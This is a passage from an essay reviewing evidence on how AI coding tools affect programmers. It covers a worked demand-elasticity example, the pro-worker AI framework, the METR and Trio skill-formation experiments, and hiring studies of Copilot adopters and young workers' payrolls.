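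More software might not mean more programmers. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, argues that companies run short of good ideas before they run short of developers, and that restaurant owners and teachers who never employed a programmer will build much of the new software. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had already passed up at least one software purchase because agents let it build what it needed. This could create work for those organisations' own developers while reducing it for developers at software vendors.

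Other trades offer mixed precedents. Fortune (2026) notes that cash machines didn't expand bank-teller employment in the long run, and that accounting software sharply reduced bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry as a whole grew. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that professionals will keep most of the new software work, since amateurs can't take responsibility for production systems. But they acknowledge that today's engineers may not be the people who adapt best to that work.

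### A worked example

The programmer Kent Beck notes that replacing labour with machines should reduce the number of programmers, while cheaper programs should increase it. Both effects can occur at once, and economists compare them by breaking a job into tasks and asking which ones a machine speeds up.

If a team needs 100 hours to build a feature and spends 40 of them writing code, a tool that halves the coding time cuts the total to 80 hours. If the team builds no more than before, it has a fifth less work. To keep everyone employed at the same hours, it must build 25% more, since 80 × 1.25 = 100.

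Customers will buy that much more only if the price falls and they respond to it. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. Suppose labour is the firm's only cost and the price falls in step with it, to 0.8 of the old level. If *e* is constant, sales rise to 0.8^(−*e*) times their old level. Each sale needs 0.8 of the old labour, so total labour becomes 0.8 × 0.8^(−*e*), or 0.8^(1−*e*), times its old level. At *e* = 0.5, employment falls by about 11%. At 1 it stays the same, and at 1.5 it rises by about 12%.

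Firms may keep part of the saving as profit. If the price falls by only 10% when *e* is 1.5, sales rise by 17% and employment falls by about 6%. Strong demand therefore protects jobs only if competition forces prices down. The effect on jobs also depends on the share of time developers spend coding. Across the range of estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for that share, if coding time halved, output would have to rise by between 5% and 44% to keep every job.

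Total hours can stay the same while the split between junior and senior developers changes. Suppose juniors and seniors each contribute 50 of the original 100 hours, and that juniors spend 60% of their time coding while seniors spend 20%. The tool cuts the junior work in a feature from 50 hours to 35 and the senior work from 50 to 45. If output then rises by 25%, the team needs 43.75 junior hours and 56.25 senior hours where it once needed 50 of each, so junior work falls by 12.5% and senior work rises by 12.5%. To keep all the junior work, output would have to rise by 43%, which requires an elasticity of about 1.6.

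Practitioners in *Coding With AI* (2025) confirm that faster coding also lengthens review. If review took 15 of a feature's original 100 hours and grows by half, it adds 7.5 hours. The feature then takes 87.5 hours, and output needs to rise by only 14% to keep total hours level. If seniors do all the extra review, their share of the work rises further.

| Case | Hours per feature | Extra output needed to keep total hours | Junior hours at that output | Senior hours at that output |
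|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | None | 50 | 50 |
| Coding time halves | 80 | 25% | 43.75 | 56.25 |
| Coding time halves, senior review grows by half | 87.5 | 14% | 40 | 60 |

Extra review protects jobs by making the tool less useful. But it also limits the fall in price to 12.5%, so at a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, employment rises by about 7% instead of 12%.

The numbers are invented, but two other papers also point to worse outcomes for juniors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) uses the same kind of framework and predicts displacement mainly among junior developers and offshore teams. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that hiring fell most for junior, coding-heavy roles at firms that adopted Copilot. AI tools could therefore increase the total number of developer jobs while reducing the number open to beginners.

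### Would coding tools count as "pro-worker"?

The example keeps the list of tasks fixed. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that new tasks were workers' main protection against automation in the past. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

Acemoglu and colleagues count a technology as unambiguously pro-worker only if it creates new work that needs new expertise, as fibre-optic networks did for electricians. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, and a better version makes her faster still, but her pay may fall if the price of the work drops far enough. A robot that installs the cable makes her expertise obsolete. A blood oximeter lets a medical technician do what once took several specialists, which helps the technician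 but may hurt the specialists.

They use the definition to judge the design of three imagined tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator gives step-by-step orders to anyone who can use a screwdriver. The Assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and generates practice cases. Liftoff trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

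An agent that turns a manager's request into working software without a programmer resembles the Automator. A coding assistant that explains unfamiliar code and leaves the decisions to its user is closer to the mechanics' Assistant, although it also lets juniors compete for work that only seniors could do before. The equivalent of Liftoff would prepare programmers for work that barely exists yet. Most coding tools on sale mix the first two designs, and the move from assistants to agents has pushed them towards the Automator, so as a class they don't pass the test. Acemoglu and colleagues list coding among the roles that AI seems likely to automate. However, a tool can fail the test without being anti-worker, as the electric cable stripper does.

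Supervising agents could be the new task that changes the conclusion, if it needs scarce expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both direct traffic, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000, mainly because controllers need years of training and guards at most a few days. Newport in effect expects the supervisor of agents to resemble the guard. But faults in plausible code are hard to find, which suggests that the supervisor will be closer to the controller, at least until agents can find the faults themselves.

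Whether an AI tool expands workers' jobs depends partly on its design and partly on how the saved time is used. American patent examiners now have an AI search tool that answers in seconds where the old one took hours. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker, provided examiners use the saved time for deeper comparisons they couldn't make before. If examiners only process applications faster, the tool saves labour without making their expertise more valuable. Employers can likewise let programmers spend the saved hours on security checks they used to skip, or give them more of the same tickets.

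Because the definition depends on circumstances, it is easy to attack. The economist Joshua Gans also wants more equal outcomes but doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for governments to steer. These objections are stronger against a policy that must classify products in advance than against a programmer or union asking how a particular tool affects a particular job.

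Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why employers might prefer the Automator even when the Assistant would produce more. When a profitable product depends on workers' knowledge, those workers can often earn more than they would elsewhere. Making them replaceable lets shareholders take some of that premium, so shareholders can gain even if total productivity falls. Highly paid programmers are an obvious target. Dash's suspicion about investors could therefore be right without any conspiracy, though the research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite concerns automation in general rather than coding tools.

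## Experiments on speed and learning

The worked example above assumed that an AI tool halves the time a team spends writing code. Experiments can test such assumptions. If chance decides who gets the tool, or which tasks it may help with, the keenest or most skilled programmers are unlikely to all end up on one side of the comparison. Experiments can also test whether people learn less when a tool helps them, which arguments about deskilling have had little direct evidence for or against.

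Early trials suggested that AI tools made developers faster. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. GitHub's researchers asked 95 freelancers to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. At Google, 96 developers tried a more realistic task, and those with AI features were 21% faster, though the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for skill and familiarity with the task. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of agents, describes the results of controlled experiments as mostly but not uniformly positive.

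The trials' results are hard to combine because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or related concepts, and a typical study uses about five of them. The time someone takes to finish a task chosen in advance is one of the easier measures to interpret.

### METR's first trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed real work instead of a set exercise. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked through 246 bug fixes and new features in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer first described a task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin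 flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use no AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their own time, including time spent on corrections after review.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the AI tasks being somewhat harder, according to the developers' own forecasts. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

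Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They knew these projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the tools did not pick up. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five, but warn that the evidence on any single cause is only suggestive.

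Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they misjudged the time. A programmer might reasonably prefer two hours of easy work to a hundred minutes of hard work, so a slower tool can still be good for the person using it. An employer who counted lines of code might also have missed the slowdown, because developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour on the AI tasks.

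Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slowed programmers in general. They thought it might save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to change the result. Developers have since replaced the tools the trial tested, so its measurement of speed is now mainly of historical interest. Its finding that developers misjudged their own speed is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports.

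### The follow-up and its biases

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

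METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls these data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because the coin flip would have taken AI away for half their tasks. They were probably the developers who expected AI to help them most, and leaving them out makes the measured time saving too small.

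Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. This also makes the time saving look too small, since the missing tasks are the ones where AI would have helped most. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse, because someone who would give up AI for the higher rate may not do so for the lower one.

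*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), by an outside analyst, supports this account of the bias. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so removing more of those tasks would lower the average. Even 12% is far less than a cut from twenty hours to two. I suspect that the most dramatic cases never entered the trial and that developers were still overestimating what AI did for them, but the data cannot separate these two explanations.

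Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI is too low, and the time saved by using AI again looks too small.

The remaining problems could push the estimate either way:

- A developer who works on something else while an agent runs may count the waiting time or leave it out. Counting all of it makes AI look slow, and counting none of it may hide time spent supervising.
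- Some developers wrote more or fewer tests and documents depending on whether they had AI. If AI users did more of this, the clock undervalues AI, and if they did less, it flatters AI.
- Some picked different tasks because agents were good at them. This overstates how much time AI would save on the work they used to do.

METR considers these three problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks, and thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real saving. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits how far off the estimates can be.

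These estimates are too uncertain to forecast employment from, even if we knew exactly how demand responds to price. If a saving of 18% applied to all of a team's work, the team would have to produce 22% more to keep everyone's hours the same. With a saving of 4%, it would have to produce only about 4% more. Across the interval for returning developers, the required change in output runs from an 8% decrease to a 61% increase.

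In May 2026 METR also published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast. That is a far larger speedup than either trial measured, and developers in the first trial were wrong when asked to estimate how much AI had sped them up.

### Learning a new library

The best direct test of whether programmers learn less with AI comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

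Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read and find faults in code that used it. The quiz didn't test code writing, because programmers can easily look up syntax.

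The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the other group scored roughly 15 points higher. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred trials. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but that difference could easily be chance. The time limit may have made it look smaller, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

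The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15%, but gives the percentage as 17%. Anthropic's post on the trial gives the averages as 50% and 67%, but its chart shows about 50% and 65%, which fits the 4.15-point gap better. Anthropic also describes the participants as "mostly junior", although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. These discrepancies don't change the main result, but 15 percentage points is the safer figure to quote.

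Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little commercial reason to want this result. Shen and Tamkin also registered their plan and marking scheme before running the trial. A small imbalance may have helped the group without AI, since six of its members got full marks on a preliminary test of related knowledge, compared with three in the AI group.

The screen recordings suggest why the AI group learned less. The median participant with AI ran into one error, compared with three for the median participant without it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for it. People without AI had to work out what had gone wrong, and the gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults, a skill programmers need to check an agent's work. One participant who had used AI admitted getting "lazy" and skimming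 the introduction to Trio.

In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, largely because people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the instructions, and most of the time saving disappeared in the main trial. This suggests that the assistant saved time mainly by helping with syntax, which fits Dash's experience that AI is most helpful with details a programmer has forgotten and doesn't need to remember. The AI group did worse on the quiz in both the pilot and the main trial.

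### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had worked.

| What the participant did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
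| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, at least as high as the group without AI, while the twelve in the first three averaged about 33%. The AI group's lower average therefore came entirely from people who relied on the assistant instead of reasoning through the work themselves, and some of them saved no time. The slowest and lowest-scoring group repeatedly used AI to fix errors.

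The participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny, so the results don't show that programmers only need to ask better questions. Curious or able people may be more likely to ask about concepts, and they might have scored well with any tool. To find out whether asking about concepts itself helps, researchers would have to assign people to do it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a similar trial outside programming, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Their practice scores rose even more, and they had no detectable loss in the exam. This is better evidence than the table above that a tool's design affects what people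 learn, and it supports the distinction Acemoglu and colleagues draw between tools that teach and tools that take over.

Other learning experiments have had mixed results. Fan describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. In another, students who had studied with a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than others on a surprise test after 45 days. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults logic puzzles and found that those with cheap AI help improved less than those with none, but the difference could have been due to chance. So AI help doesn't always reduce learning, and the Trio result may not apply to other ways of learning to program.

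The Trio quiz also came minutes after the task, so it measured what people had just taken in. Skill builds up over months, and someone who will use a library again tomorrow has a reason to go back and understand it, but the participants received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could. An employer who pushes junior programmers to hurry would create similar conditions, though, and Shen and Tamkin worry about that case. They also expect agents to reduce learning further because the user does less of the work. That seems likely to me, but they tested only a chat assistant.

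### Whether the next programmer pays

Even if AI saves one programmer time, it may produce code that is harder for the next programmer to change. Borg and colleagues tested this in a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, programmers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI and some without. In the second, 75 new people each received one of the finished programs at random and extended it without AI. Across both phases, 95% of participants were professional developers.

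Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between people who inherited code written with AI and people who inherited code written without it. The median times were 136 and 173 minutes respectively, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.56), and the interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The quality of the resulting code did not differ significantly either.

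The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, the chance was about 57%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large maintenance burden, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also covered only one handover, and code that many developers change over several years could become bloated in ways that adding a single feature would not reveal. In addition, every program that reached the second phase had already passed its tests.

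In the first phase, the AI users' median time was 30.7% lower. Borg and colleagues assigned AI in this phase to programmers who already preferred to use it, although people often cite the figure as if it came from the randomized part of the study. The two groups could therefore have differed in other ways, and the group without AI did have more advanced Java programmers.

Some of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the tool the study used to measure code quality, or for Equal Experts, a software consultancy. They collected the data in late 2024 and early 2025, when participants mainly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The reassuring result therefore applies to code that a person helped write. Borg and colleagues also cite research on 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. Those projects produced code faster at first, but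 their code became more complex and triggered more automatic warnings. That comparison was not randomized, but it followed real projects over a longer period, so it is better evidence of how code problems accumulate.

### Ten thousand competitive programmers

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, a period that covers the arrival of both Copilot and ChatGPT. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for a rating like the one in chess.

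Yao could not see who used AI, so he inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits AI-written solutions should succeed more often at the first attempt, need fewer attempts for each problem and make fewer quick corrections. Yao combined these signs into a score and compared it with how much each person's rating rose after ChatGPT's release.

Among users who did not appear in the records of two elite contests, those who scored one standard deviation higher for AI-like style gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain of 300. Yao found no clear relationship among users who did appear in those records. The elite contests ban AI and supervise their finals in person, so people who rely on AI to solve problems for them are unlikely to get that far. Among those who started competing after Copilot appeared and reached the university finals, a bigger shift towards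 AI-like practice went with slightly higher team scores.

Yao's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising, others use it to practise better, and the contests filter out the first group. This resembles the split in the Trio trial. The link with slower improvement also fits this explanation, since it was strongest among people who started after Copilot's launch and close to zero among those who started before 2019.

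Yao reports most of the serious reasons for doubt. The change in practice style did not clearly begin when the AI tools came out. It was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer, and absent on the easiest ones. Users on the open site whose own style became more AI-like improved no less than others. A fairly weak hidden difference between users could also explain the result. Ratings are also relative, so if AI slowed everyone's learning equally, the ratings would not show it.

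I give this study little weight on its own. Its result is in the same direction as the Trio trial's for people who hand over the work, but it could reflect something other than AI. An 18-point shortfall would also be small next to the 15-percentage-point gap on the quiz, as far as the two can be compared.

### Skills that programmers already have

None of the studies discussed here tested experimentally whether experienced programmers lose skills they already had. The participants in the Trio trial were learning something new. METR timed work and did not test ability. Yao uses "erosion" for skill that fails to form and explicitly excludes the decay of existing skill. Fan's review covers many experiments on learning with AI but describes none that tested developers for this kind of loss.

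The closest evidence comes from other professions. Yao cites research on doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The research compared results before and after the introduction, so other changes over that period could have contributed. By contrast, in an experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had worked with AI for three months did better than a control group on a task without it, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. Neither result is conclusive for programmers. Spotting a growth on a screen depends on quick perception, and a programmer who reviews an agent's code all day may be getting practice that the doctors were not.

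A proper test would assign some experienced programmers to work without AI for several months and compare how well everyone finds faults without AI before and after. Such a test would be hard to run now. METR struggled to find people who would give up AI on half their tasks, even for pay. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Employers would also have to let some of their programmers stop using the tools for months, and many employers are pressing programmers to use them more.

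## Hiring, headcount and output at firms using the tools

Experiments can show whether a programmer works faster with AI, but employers decide whether faster work leads to fewer jobs, so economists also study hiring records, payrolls and the activity logs of software teams. These records are hard to interpret because firms choose when to adopt a tool. Early buyers of AI tools tend to be large, growing firms, whose hiring would differ from other firms' even without AI.

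The timing makes the tools' effect on hiring harder to isolate. Technical hiring at large firms started falling in March 2022, as the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and ten months before GitHub launched the business version of Copilot. Raymond and Dillon show how a simple comparison can mislead. They compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, but their technical headcount rose by about 7%. Neither figure measures Copilot's effect, because the buyers had hired heavily in the boom of 2021, so their hiring had further to fall and their workforce had already grown.

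### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon got around this problem by using contract review dates that firms had set before they could buy Copilot. All 5,414 firms in their study already paid GitHub to store their code, and their contracts came up for review about once a year. At a review, the firm's legal, security and purchasing staff meet GitHub's salespeople. Getting them together at other times takes effort, so firms tend to make changes around the review. Before Copilot existed, the share of firms adding GitHub licences rose from roughly 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

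The researchers took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records for December 2022, a month before the launch. Firms had set these dates without knowing about Copilot, so the researchers could use hiring at a firm with an October 2023 review to estimate roughly what a firm with a February review would have done without its early chance to buy. Firms also did not rush to buy before their reviews. About 4% of those without Copilot bought it in each of the preceding months, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review.

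A year after a review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and their quarterly technical hiring was about 7% lower. If reviews affected hiring only by leading some firms to buy Copilot, that extra fifth of firms must account for the whole 7% drop, so their own hiring must have fallen by much more. Dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption (−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34, with hiring in logarithms) gives an estimated 29% fall in technical hiring at firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. For a firm with the average number of hires, that means about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55.

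The calculation fails if reviews also affected hiring in another way, for instance because firms set their budgets at the same time of year. Raymond and Dillon found that reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. But they could follow firms for only two quarters after those reviews, and the fall in hiring after post-launch reviews came mainly in the third and fourth quarters. Their check on accountants is more convincing, because a general hiring freeze should have reduced accountant hiring too, and accountant hiring didn't fall in the four quarters after a review. Firms with early reviews were also larger, because GitHub's salespeople had signed up the biggest customers early in the year, but allowing for size and industry barely changed the results.

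The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval around the 29% fall runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of 9%, so it includes zero. The simple comparison between reviewed and waiting firms is more precise. Twelve months after a review, monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower at reviewed firms, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

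Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Microsoft's preferred result is unclear, since a tool that reduces hiring may put off programmers but appeal to the executives who pay for it. A more important limit is that the employment data end in June 2025. Until then Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions in a chat window, and Anthropic first offered Claude Code to business customers that August. The study therefore measures the effect of coding assistants, before agents spread in large firms.

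### Which hires disappeared

To see which jobs Copilot affected, Raymond and Dillon estimated how much coding each job involved. They collected LinkedIn users' own descriptions of technical jobs started between 2018 and 2022, and had a language model score how much of each description was about writing, testing and fixing code. Software engineers scored highest, at 47%. Infrastructure engineers scored 19% and systems engineers 7%.

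Hiring fell for junior positions in coding-heavy roles. Neither seniority nor the amount of coding in a role predicted the decline by itself. After a review, the estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four coding-heavy roles and positive in the other four, which include infrastructure and security engineering. The estimates for single roles are noisy, but the difference between the two groups is among the study's most statistically secure results.

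The researchers estimate that hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, with an interval from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into coding-heavy roles, and they estimate that adoption cuts that share to 52%.

The researchers found no significant change in the number of experienced software engineers hired, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable fall. Firms became choosier after a review. New hires into experienced posts had about 1.3 more years of potential experience, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Recruitment into these posts from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while internal moves did not fall. These figures compare firms that had been reviewed with firms still waiting for a review, so the changes at firms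 that bought Copilot because of a review were probably larger.

This is evidence against one version of the deskilling argument. If employers were redesigning programming so that less skilled people could do it, they should have lowered their requirements, but these firms asked for more experience in experienced posts and left the requirements for junior posts unchanged. The results fit the worry about beginners much better, since these firms also hired fewer juniors.

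Firms wanted fewer beginners, even though beginners often gain the most speed from AI in experiments. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior's coding tasks are easier to specify and hand over, whereas an experienced engineer's coding is mixed with design and coordination. An experienced engineer with Copilot may do the small tasks that used to go to a junior. This is plausible, but the data don't show who did which tasks. They also can't show whether managers were responding to time Copilot had already saved or to savings they expected later.

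Some programmers fear that AI will help employers move work to cheaper countries. The estimates show no shift of technical hiring to India, the firms' main offshore location, but they are too imprecise to rule one out.

### Why headcount can stay level

A large change in hiring can take years to show up in headcount, because headcount also includes everyone already on the staff. The average firm in the study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or about 2% of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after a review, which they can't distinguish from no change. They calculate that the fall in hiring would have to last about two years before they could detect its effect on headcount in their data.

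Suppose a firm has 100 programmers. Each year 20 leave and 20 join, and 10 of the new hires are juniors. If the firm cuts junior hiring by 40%, it hires 6 juniors instead of 10, and the team shrinks to 96 in the first year, which few employees would notice. If nothing else changed, the team would be down to 80 after five years. In practice, fewer people may leave because other firms are hiring less too, so headcount may fall more slowly or not at all.

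The finding of "no change" in headcount is therefore weaker than it sounds. The 1.6% is an average across all the firms that had reached a review, and most of them did not adopt Copilot because of the review. Scaling it up in the same way as the hiring figure would imply a fall of around 8% at the firms that did, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise.

Departures also showed no significant change, and across all reviewed firms the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. The range is again much wider for firms that adopted because of a review. With fewer openings elsewhere, people who keep their jobs may still have less power to ask for a raise, which is the loss of leverage that Dash describes.

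### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Across the whole sample, average technical hiring fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. This fall is also 29%, by coincidence, but it includes firms that never bought Copilot and reflects causes other than Copilot. Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's share of the fall under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of the fall due to Copilot |
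|---|---|
| Every firm responds like the average firm that reached a review | 10% |
| Only the share of buyers whose timing depended on a review cut hiring | 19% |
| Every buyer cut hiring as much as those firms did | 51% |

Even if every buyer responded as strongly as the firms in the natural experiment, wider conditions explain about half of the drop, and under the other two assumptions they explain more than four-fifths. Their share could be below half, because the firms that bought Copilot earliest could have cut hiring by even more. But hiring also slowed sharply at firms that never bought it, from a monthly rate of 2.7% at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024.

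The other likely causes are higher interest rates, a correction after firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The study cannot determine how much each of these mattered.

### Young workers on American payrolls

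More recent evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, so its data include a year in which agents were spreading. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. The exposed group is now 19% smaller than it would have been if it had grown as fast as the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap.

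Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap came from reduced hiring, as in the Copilot study. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs did not rise. Software development is one of the occupations with a large fall, but the pattern is much the same when computer occupations are excluded, so a slump confined to the technology industry can't explain it.

Some economists, including Iscenko and Curto Millet, argue that interest rates could explain the fall, since they started rising a few months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the jobs most exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but little exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity only narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also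 kept widening after rates had peaked. But they concede that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss what happened at software firms that had depended on cheap borrowing.

The pandemic explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones in 2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the 2020 gain by late 2022. The remaining 17 took young workers in exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position, which a return to normal would not explain.

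The result is more sensitive to education. When the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9. Perhaps something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disruption to their studies during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of written knowledge people learn at university, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

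In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a reply to critics, the researchers also conceded that the fall in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024 under their strictest controls, which remove changes that affect a whole firm. They attribute both the earlier decline and the "precipitous decline" among young software developers at least partly to other factors. In August they added in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that these strict estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of method.

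ADP's customers are not typical of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two figures were much closer, at 23 and 21 points respectively. Many programmers work in these sectors, so the payroll figures may be a better guide to programming than to the economy as a whole.

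Pay has changed much less than employment. For a while, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though this may only be because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of many programmers' income. So far, the data give little support to the prediction that employers would keep the same jobs but pay less for them.

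The payroll study acknowledges that it can't establish cause on its own. The Copilot study finds the same pattern with a stronger method, which makes it more likely that AI accounts for some of the gap, but it also suggests that AI doesn't account for all of it.

### The Danish results

The best-known study to find no effect is Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). It linked Danish surveys about chatbot use to official employment records and found no significant effect on workers' earnings or hours.

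*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a later working paper from Denmark's central bank, qualifies this result. It compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported none, measuring how far each firm's employment later departed from its 2021–2022 trend. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen about 11% further below trend than at the non-adopters. The fall came through reduced hiring, and wages did not respond.

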